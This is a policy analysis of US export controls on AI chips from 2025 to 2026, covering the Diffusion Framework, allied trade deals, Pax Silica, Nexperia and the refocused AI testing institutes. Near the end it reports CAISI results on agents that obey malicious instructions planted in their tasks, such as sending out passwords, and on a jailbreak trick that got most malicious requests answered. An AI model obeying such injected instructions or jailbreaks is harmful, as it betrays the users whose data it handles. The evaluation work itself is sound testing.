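Approved operators had to meet NIST's catalogue of security controls at the strictest level the US government applies to its own unclassified cloud services. An assessor accredited under the American programme had to certify this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, or an alarm system had to bring a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to keep controlled model weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection, to stop thieves from quietly copying the weights.

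BIS also wanted evidence of where the chips were. Operators had to report their stocks twice a year and allow inspections. Those with national approval also had to list their customers and show that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. A long delay could mean that a chip was farther away than its owner claimed.

Partner governments had to make commitments too. A company could get national approval only if its government had an arrangement with Washington, and it could lose that approval if either government ended the arrangement. The regulation included a list for countries that earned a doubled limit through such commitments, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule.

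The Framework thus made access to chips depend on American security standards, but not on safety testing. An operator had to protect a powerful model from theft, but did not have to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Both the US AI Safety Institute and the security catalogue belonged to NIST, but BIS used only the catalogue. One reason may be that checking whether a server room has windows is much easier than getting two institutes to agree on a model's score.

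### How partners and companies reacted

The European Commission objected on the day BIS issued the rule. Only ten of the 27 EU members were in the first group, although goods are supposed to move freely among all of them. A German distributor would have needed American permission to send a controlled server to Poland. In a joint statement, commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on selected member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

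Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticised the decision to put Poland in the middle group and pushed for a change. Poland is a NATO member and a large buyer of American weapons, so a lack of trust does not easily explain the decision. The Swiss government also raised its classification with Washington. Israel was in the middle group even though it hosts Nvidia's largest research centre outside the United States.

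Other governments negotiated with the United States. India had little to worry about at first, because the national computing programme it announced that January involved fewer than 20,000 AI chips. In February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to prepare a plan for American AI infrastructure in India. Singapore brought up access to advanced chips in its tariff talks with Washington. The United Arab Emirates, which wanted far more chips than its national limit allowed, sent its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, to Washington in March.

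Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would weaken American competitiveness. In February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China if they could not count on American supplies. Both companies stood to lose sales. The AI developer Anthropic defended the Framework in April and wanted parts of it tightened. It proposed a lower limit for purchases without a licence, because smugglers could split a large order among many small buyers. But it also wanted to let middle-group countries with secure data centres buy more chips through agreements with Washington.

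### Why the Trump administration dropped it

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Framework and write a replacement. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe. The new administration also preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. Trump began a visit to the Gulf that same day, where he announced large chip and data-centre deals.

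Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued in place of the rule. They covered the training of AI models for Chinese companies, the diversion of chips to China, and the legal risks of using China's own advanced chips. None set limits for countries or security standards for data centres.

The Framework stayed in the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of Congress, found that the promise not to enforce the Framework was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The department had told GAO that its announcement was only the first step towards a formal repeal.

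This left exporters unsure about older rules that the Framework had moved or rewritten. Since November 2023 BIS had required a licence to send AI chips to Chinese-owned companies, even outside China. The Framework moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so it was unclear whether it still applied once BIS stopped enforcing the Framework. BIS did not confirm that the requirement still applied until 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice.

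### The drafts and the rule of 2026

The Commerce Department came close to another worldwide licensing system in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in March that officials had drafted a rule requiring American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Under the draft, exports of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a fairly simple review, while larger clusters might be subject to American site visits, according to Capital Brief. If one company wanted more than 200,000 in a single country, the host government would have to make security commitments and match the project with investment in American AI. For comparison, TrendForce noted that the British company Nscale was planning to supply about 200,000 chips.

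The investment condition was new, since the Framework had asked governments only for security commitments. Tom's Hardware reported that the Commerce Department denied it was bringing back the Framework. On 13 March the department withdrew a replacement rule it had sent for White House review two weeks earlier, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

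BIS finally repealed most of the Framework in November 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule has no national limits on computing power and removes the control on model weights, though Washington had by then restricted some models through a June 2026 order on Anthropic. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule keeps two parts of the Framework, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

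The new rule revives sorting partners by risk, but for far fewer countries. It adds a licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, so they again have an advantage over local operators. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

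The other main change concerns renting computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that access to it over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP (only about 760 H100s) to Chinese-owned companies. The Framework had addressed this risk mainly by restricting what data-centre operators could do for foreign customers, especially training the most advanced models.

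### Would the limits have driven partners to China?

Chinese suppliers had few AI chips to sell in 2025, which weakens Smith's warning that limits would help them. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. Half of them would have filled only two national limits of 50,000, and Huawei's chips were weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI later estimated that China had a small share of AI computing capacity, which also suggests that it had little to spare.

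Buying Chinese chips was also risky under the Framework. Approved operators had to show that they did not depend on them, so a company that filled a shortfall with Huawei chips could have lost access to American ones. Political pressure may have discouraged such purchases even without the rule. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using 3,000 Huawei AI chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within about a day.

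The warning is more convincing over a longer period. A government planning data centres for the 2030s might want a second supplier, even an inferior one, if Washington can change the limit every year. BIS never enforced the Framework, so the warning was not tested.

Singapore's response to the November 2026 rule is the closest thing to a test so far. Its government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Singapore has unusually strong reasons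 to protect its reputation as a trading hub, so Brazil or Indonesia may react differently.

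## May 2025 to mid-2026: trade deals, a supply-chain coalition and American reversals

After BIS stopped enforcing the tiers in May 2025, no single American rule set out what a partner had to do to get advanced chips. Over the following year, the Trump administration tried to get partners to follow its policy through warnings, trade deals, packaged exports of American AI and a new supply-chain coalition. It also changed several of its controls, one within six weeks, which gave partners a reason to wait before copying them.

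### A warning in June and a plan in July

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, complained to Congress that allies were falling behind. He called it unacceptable that "other countries undermine US export controls by backfilling" and threatened to act alone if the Netherlands, Japan and others did not match US controls, according to van Gerven's *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (2025). Kessler did not specify which controls he meant. Van Gerven suggests it was those on servicing, because the Dutch government reportedly still let ASML maintain machines in China. If so, Kessler was repeating a request Alan Estevez had made in March 2024. BIS could carry out the threat without new powers by withdrawing the exemption that Dutch and Japanese exporters had held since December 2024.

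On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 measures for government departments. The plan did not change any export rule. CNAS (2025) published the text with comments from its staff. Under the plan, the United States should encourage partners to "follow U.S. controls, and not backfill". If they do backfill, it should use the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs. A secondary tariff punishes a country for its dealings with a third one. For example, the United States might raise tariffs on Japanese cars because a Japanese company had sold etching machines to China.

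The plan also called for agreements among small groups of countries, to avoid relying on large treaty bodies such as Wassenaar. The agreements were to cover existing American controls "and all future controls", so an ally that accepted would be promising to follow rules Washington had not yet written. CoCom never required that much of its members, since any of them could object to a change in its lists.

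Another proposal was to control the components of chipmaking machines, because the United States and its allies mostly control complete machines. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS supported the idea but warned that it would fail unless the other producing countries joined, since their companies would take over the sales. Her colleague Emily Kilcrease thought the plan relied too much on threats that allies already knew about. She proposed agreements that reward countries for tightening their controls, for instance with faster American licensing. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) similarly found little in the plan to attract allies.

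These negotiations take specialists who know the equipment in detail. CSIS reported in 2026 that BIS had sharply cut staff-level contact with foreign governments and lost many employees, including some who negotiated earlier deals.

### American AI as a package

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order setting up the American AI Exports Program, through which groups of companies propose complete AI systems for sale abroad. For example, a group could offer a foreign health ministry the chips, data centre, model and software for using AI in its hospitals, perhaps with a loan from the US Export-Import Bank. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support. American diplomats and trade officials then help to find buyers, partly through a website described in Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership*.

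CNAS staff liked this approach. Vivek Chilukuri pointed out that Huawei had often won contracts for mobile networks by bundling equipment with financing and support. Janet Egan expected complete packages to make governments less eager to build their own expensive AI systems. That prospect may worry some governments, because a country that buys everything from one American group has few alternatives if Washington changes its export rules.

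The programme also requires less of partner governments than the tiers did. The packages must meet American security requirements, but the buyer's government does not have to change its own export controls. Washington used trade negotiations to seek such changes.

### What the EU and Malaysia promised

In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published jointly with the United States on 21 August, the EU said it "intends" to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also "plans" to work with Washington to adopt "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States", to keep technology from leaking to countries the two sides distrust. Once the EU has adopted them, Washington will try to make the chip exports easier.

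The two sides added the passage on leakage after announcing the outline of the deal in July, as the German Marshall Fund's *Trade Explainer* (2025) points out. Export Compliance Daily, in *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025), took it to suggest that Washington would hold back the chips until the EU had improved its safeguards. The wording is weaker than that, because it includes a promise to help with exports later but no ban on them in the meantime. Since May, even Polish companies had been able to buy the chips without a licence.

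In a separate paragraph, both sides "agree" to cooperate on export controls. The verb is firmer, but the paragraph lists no goods and does not require either side to match the other's controls. The Commission could not have promised much more, because national governments decide on export licences.

Malaysia accepted much stronger language in October. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) requires Malaysia to use its domestic regulatory process to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not backfill sales that those controls block. The article does not specify whether "in force" covers only the controls that existed at signing or also later ones. If it covers later ones, Malaysia would have to keep copying American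 rules without any say in them.

The article's wording on named companies is more cautious. Malaysia would cooperate, as far as its own laws allow, "with a view to restricting" its citizens' dealings with companies on the Entity List. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when applying US export controls.

| | EU, August 2025 | Malaysia, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
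| Form | Political statement | Signed agreement that takes effect only after both sides complete their legal procedures |
| Export controls | Plans for matching security requirements; cooperation | Duty to align with all US unilateral controls and prevent backfilling |
| Companies on the Entity List | Not mentioned | Cooperation towards restricting dealings |
| What Washington offers | Will try to facilitate chip exports | May take cooperation into account |
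| Legal effect | None | None until it enters into force |

The EU clause has never been legally binding, so neither side can breach it in court.

The Malaysian clause would bind only if the agreement entered into force, 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have finished their legal procedures. Malaysians criticised the deal heavily, and even the trade minister who negotiated it conceded that it was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia had made its promises largely to get its tariff down to 19%, and the ruling removed that tariff's legal basis.

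Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" in March, according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). He soon retracted this, and his ministry said he had misspoken, according to *Malaysia Seeks Clarity From Washington*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) noted that neither government had given the written notice needed to end the agreement. In July Johari was still promising to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Because the agreement was unratified, Malaysia was not bound to carry out the alignment clause it had signed.

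Johari still hoped to benefit from the agreement. On 1 December he told parliament that American tariffs on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, combining an existing 10% over forced labour with a possible 18% over excess production capacity. Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reported that he wanted Washington to respect the 19% ceiling. But even a ratified agreement might not have helped, because Article 7.4 lets either side impose extra tariffs against unfair trade practices. Malaysia, which had required permits for re-exports of American AI chips since July 2025, was also still subject to the American chip-licensing rule of November 2026 despite signing the agreement.

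### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to make the supply chain for chips and AI less dependent on China. The first partners were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, India in February, and the Netherlands and the European Commission on 23 June. Taiwan took part in the launch meeting but did not sign.

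The declaration covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy through chip factories to data centres and AI models. Its signatories say they intend to invest together, reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, and keep sensitive technology away from "countries of concern". The declaration is not a treaty, and Pax Silica, unlike CoCom, has no common control list, so a government can sign without changing any of its licensing decisions.

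This helps explain why the Dutch government signed while fighting an American bill. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had gone to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, which would let the United States stop ASML from selling and servicing older machines in China. Those machines account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, according to Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026).

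The Netherlands had attended the launch in December but did not sign then. Its government said it had waited so that it could join alongside its European partners. Gore-Langton adds that the cabinet wanted to look like a reliable partner, hoping to convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. If so, signing was part of the campaign against the bill. Only a few weeks earlier, the same government had blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the Dutch system for logging in to public services, because it feared that American law could be used to reach data held in the Netherlands.

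### Nvidia's chips for China

While Washington was asking allies to give up sales to China, it kept changing its policy on American sales there. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay below the October 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government reversed itself and promised licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, so Nvidia sold very few.

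The next reversal mattered more. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the government taking 25%. The two chips are far apart on the TPP measure that BIS uses for computing power:

$$\frac{\text{H200}}{\text{H20}} \approx \frac{15{,}800}{2{,}400} \approx 6.6$$

In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. Sellers must have the chips tested independently in the United States and show that the exports will not cause shortages for American customers. For each product, they may send China at most half as much total computing power as they sell to American customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so BIS was now prepared to license for China the kind of chip it had tried to ration to Poland, a NATO ally, a year earlier.

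The administration gave several reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Other officials argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the revenue to improve its own chips. When Trump approved the H200, he stressed that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would stay off limits.

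These arguments are compatible with strict controls on chipmaking equipment, because selling China finished chips may reduce demand for Chinese ones, while selling it machines helps its factories make more. But from an ally's point of view, the policy divides the costs badly, because Nvidia can sell to China while ASML and Tokyo Electron are asked to limit their sales. Mastanduno and Martin would both expect this to weaken allied support. Geoff Gertz of CNAS wrote that the H20 decision had already left many partners unsure of the American strategy.

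It is harder to show that the reversals changed what any ally did. The Netherlands and Japan did not repeal their controls when Washington relaxed its own. Any effect is more likely to appear in how they respond to new US requests.

### Yearly permission for factories in China

South Korea had a different grievance, over its chipmakers' factories in China. Since October 2023 Samsung and SK Hynix had held open-ended permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese memory factories, and TSMC later received similar permission for its plant in Nanjing. On 29 August 2025, four days after President Lee Jae-myung met Trump in Washington, BIS announced that it would withdraw the two Korean companies' permission at the end of the year. TSMC received the same news a few days later.

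Kessler defended the decision as closing a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. The foreign companies could import equipment for their Chinese factories without individual licences, while American chipmakers could not. BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade them to make more advanced chips.

Without the old permission, a delay in one licence could again interrupt production. Around the end of December, Washington gave all three companies approvals for 2026. CSIS describes the Korean companies' approvals as temporary one-year waivers. The factories kept running, but a company considering a ten-year investment in a plant now had permission for only one year.

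The security case for annual approval is that it lets BIS check what the equipment is for and prevents the factories from becoming steadily more advanced. It also gives Washington something to bargain with every December. Seoul learned that the permission had never been secure, even in the week after a friendly summit.

### The 50% rule and its suspension

The Entity List used to cover only the companies BIS had named, so a listed Chinese manufacturer's unlisted subsidiary could usually still buy American goods. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed firms together own at least 50%. Stakes held by owners on a list of military buyers and by some companies under sanctions also counted toward the 50%.

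Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* explains how the ownership test works through a chain of companies. Suppose listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns another 15%. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule covers D too, although A and B's combined indirect stake in it is only a quarter:

$$(35\% + 15\%) \times 50\% = 25\%$$

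BIS treats C as a restricted owner in its own right, so the calculation starts again at each level. An exporter that knows a listed firm owns part of a buyer, but cannot find out how much, needs a licence before going ahead.

The rule applied outside the United States whenever the goods came under American jurisdiction. A German company selling a machine that fell under American jurisdiction because of a chip inside it would have had to investigate who owned its customer's shareholders. The German government could not easily have adopted a matching rule, because the EU has no equivalent of the Entity List.

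The rule lasted six weeks. Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and the same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on television that the United States would suspend the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025) remarked that the announcement had not come from BIS, the agency that wrote the rule. The suspension took effect on 10 November. It was part of a deal with China but applied to affiliates in every country, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

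Days before the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 through its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American companies and organisations for two months. As of early December 2026, majority ownership by a listed firm does not by itself trigger a licence requirement. But an exporter still breaks the law if it knowingly supplies a listed company through a subsidiary acting as a front, and BIS still expects exporters to carry out extra checks on affiliates.

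The administration argues that it got something valuable in return. China suspended the sweeping rare-earth controls it announced in October 2025, which would have hit manufacturers in Europe and Japan as well as American ones. In September 2026 Bessent cited the search for a broader deal with China as the reason for another extension. Allies benefited from the truce, but they also saw that Washington would trade away a control on their companies' exports in talks they had no part in, and that if they had copied the rule promptly, they would have been left enforcing it alone.

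### Nexperia

The Dutch government learned how expensive a dispute of this kind could be. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. The public record supports the following sequence:

1. In December 2024 BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List, but not Nexperia.
2. On 12 June 2025 American officials discussed Nexperia with the Dutch foreign ministry. Minutes quoted in a later Amsterdam court ruling record them as saying that the company would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to qualify for an exemption from the list.
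3. On 29 September the 50% rule brought Nexperia under the same restrictions as its owner.
4. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. This let him block decisions that might move production or knowledge out of the company. The state did not take ownership.
5. On 4 October China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips.
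6. On 7 October the court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under independent management, at the request of other Nexperia executives.
7. Within weeks carmakers around the world were short of chips. Honda stopped production in Mexico.
8. After the Trump–Xi meeting, China began to allow some exports again. On 19 November, nine days after Washington suspended the 50% rule, Karremans suspended his order.

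CSIS concludes that American pressure over the rule led "in part" to the Dutch intervention. Some influence is likely, because the minutes show that Washington wanted Zhang removed and the Dutch order came one day after the rule. But the minutes concern the terms of an exemption, and do not show American officials asking the minister to take control of a company. Karremans denied acting at Washington's request.

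The Dutch also had reasons to intervene that were unrelated to the United States. Karremans said that Zhang was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. According to the court ruling, Nexperia's managers objected that Zhang had made the company order up to $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his businesses, when it needed at most about $80 million worth. The court treated this as a possible conflict of interest under Dutch company law. Its suspension of Zhang did not depend on the American rule and remained in place after both governments suspended their measures.

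## February 2025 to early 2026: testing cooperation after Washington changes its aims

In November 2024 American officials chaired the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes. Less than three months later, under a new president, the United States declined to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Britain, which had started this series of summits at Bletchley Park, did not sign either.

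### Two refusals in Paris

According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the summit declaration of 11 February 2025. The declaration gives priority to serving the public interest, reducing digital divides and meeting the UN's development goals (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris declaration but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But the complaint about security had some basis. Ministers meeting in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by the Paris summit on when a model's risks become severe, and the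 declaration contained none.

While Britain wanted the declaration to do more about governance, the United States wanted it to do less. According to CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025).

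When reporters asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. That is a little hard to believe, given how closely the two governments work together, but Britain's stated reason for not signing could still be true.

### What the two institutes stopped and started doing

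Within days of the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said that its work "won't change", while his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to The Independent. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, Fortune (2025) reported. The government that founded the institute had described a wider remit, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

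Kyle's statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) assigns work on bias and discrimination to other programmes in the department. The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also kept the concern that models could become dangerous without people directing them, which sounds more like a safety concern than a security one.

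The American change came in June 2025 and went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The old institute had not regulated anyone. Its agreements with developers were voluntary, and CAISI kept that arrangement, along with the tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks.

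The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* adds two important tasks to CAISI's work. CAISI now evaluates the AI systems of "adversaries", including for backdoors and foreign influence. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and helps secure American "dominance" of international standards. The statement's list of tasks does not mention bias or models that escape human control.

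Partners could therefore still work with both institutes on measuring dangerous capabilities. Britain promised to test models from any country and share its research with allies. CAISI could offer its methods and its contacts with American developers, but the EU's AI Office now had to deal with a testing body whose job included opposing European regulation.

### Technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

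In autumn 2025 the White House signed "technology prosperity deals" with three countries that had testing institutes. Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, signed the deals with Japan and South Korea in late October. *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Kratsios said in Japan, "We reject global governance of AI innovation," and presented bilateral agreements as the alternative.

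All three deals are non-binding. Under the memorandum of understanding that the United States and Britain signed on 18 September, the two institutes intend to exchange staff, develop best practices for measuring AI models and improve their understanding of the most advanced ones. Much of this repeats what they agreed in April 2024.

The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) includes the aim of "harmonizing practices as applicable" between the two countries' AI guidelines and calls for "refocusing" the partnership between their testing institutes. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) uses the same word for South Korea's institute and describes the new focus as measurement and standards. The British memorandum does not use the word, perhaps because Britain had already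 refocused its institute.

| | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institutes | Measurement, advanced capabilities, staff exchanges | Measurement, industry standards, advanced models and their uses in particular sectors | Measurement and standards |
| National AI rules | "Pro-innovation" policies | Harmonised practices where applicable | Fewer burdens on technology companies, especially over where they store data |
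| Protecting technology | Research security; no mention of export controls | Rigorous enforcement of existing "protection measures", and stronger ones | Stronger protection and enforcement, including for computing power |
| Condition | Progress on a separate trade deal | None | Not stated in the White House summary |

The agreements' commitments on export controls are much weaker than those in the Malaysian trade deal of the same month. "Protection measures" presumably include Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment, but the memorandum contains no list of goods or duty to copy American rules. Firstpost's *Trump in Seoul* (2025) presents the South Korean deal as a plan to tighten AI export controls. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* describes the relevant part as "enforcement of compute protection", which could mean little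 more than stopping the diversion of chips.

The British deal stalled first, because it was to take effect only alongside progress on the trade deal the two countries had agreed in May. On 16 December 2025 Kratsios announced that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported that Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food imports had frustrated American officials. British ministers replied that they would not negotiate away the digital rules or the tax.

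*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks restarted in February 2026, but that the revival was still partial in October. The two sides had still not agreed on the tax and online safety, and companies had abandoned some of the £31 billion in investments they announced alongside the deal.

In principle, a dispute over food standards could therefore delay an exchange of AI testers. The dispute did not end the institutes' cooperation, which had begun before the deal and did not depend on it. They published a joint evaluation of a Chinese model in July 2026.

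The Japanese memorandum took effect on signature. According to MLex (2026), South Korea and the United States agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group for their memorandum and planned to announce the group's results later that year. Cole Donovan, a former State Department official, told McKenzie that such agreements could take years to produce tangible results.

### The network drops "safety" from its name

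In early December 2025, less than two weeks before the British deal was suspended, CAISI hosted the international network of institutes in San Diego. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten founding members stayed in the network.

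The new name suited a narrower programme. The ten governments disagree about regulation, but they can agree on testing practices such as recording a model's settings. In February 2026 the network published its first points of consensus on automated tests and a list of open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's work, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. NIST says CAISI's aims in the network are to promote innovation, reflect "American values" and counter authoritarian influence.

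The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first full guidance document, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), which is meant for outside evaluators of language models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance builds on existing publications, "most notably" NIST's benchmark guidance, and adds advice on getting the best performance from a model. The guidance also covers response settings and scoring rules, the two factors that made the institutes' maths scores differ when they all tested Llama in 2024.

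This is probably the clearest case of partners adopting an American testing standard in this period. The standard was also easy to adopt, because the guidance is voluntary and each government still decides which risks to test for and what to do about a bad result.

Singapore's institute also wrote about testing whole AI systems, such as a customer-service tool with access to company records, because testing only the model inside can miss problems. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or let developers train their models on the test. For cases where time and money are short, France's institute recommended that evaluators decide what to test first by asking what decision the result will inform.

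### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 on the theme of AI's "impact", emphasizing development and access more than dangerous models. More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, again rejected global governance of AI.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration without changing the position it had taken in Paris. The declaration was voluntary and created no body with authority over American companies, so signing committed Washington to little. It also helped American relations with India, which joined the Pax Silica supply-chain coalition during the summit. The testing institutes continued their discussions at the summit, but governments did not give them new powers or agree on limits for risky models.

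### Testing Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published the first large report from its new task of evaluating rivals. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

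CAISI also tested how AI agents responded to malicious instructions they came across while working on a user's task, such as an instruction to send out passwords. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as those built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

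Lutnick drew a commercial conclusion from this, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The remark was awkward as advice to allies, because American AI is foreign to them too.

CAISI's later work is more useful to an outsider. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and published an estimate of how far the model was behind. It used a statistical method from school exams, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $\delta$, its chance of success is:

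$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI then converted ability into points, with every 200 points multiplying the odds of success by about three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 got 800, so the ratio of their odds on the same task is:

$$3^{(1260 - 800)/200} \approx 12.5$$

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 has an even chance. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months.

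The individual scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) show how much this depends on the choice of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
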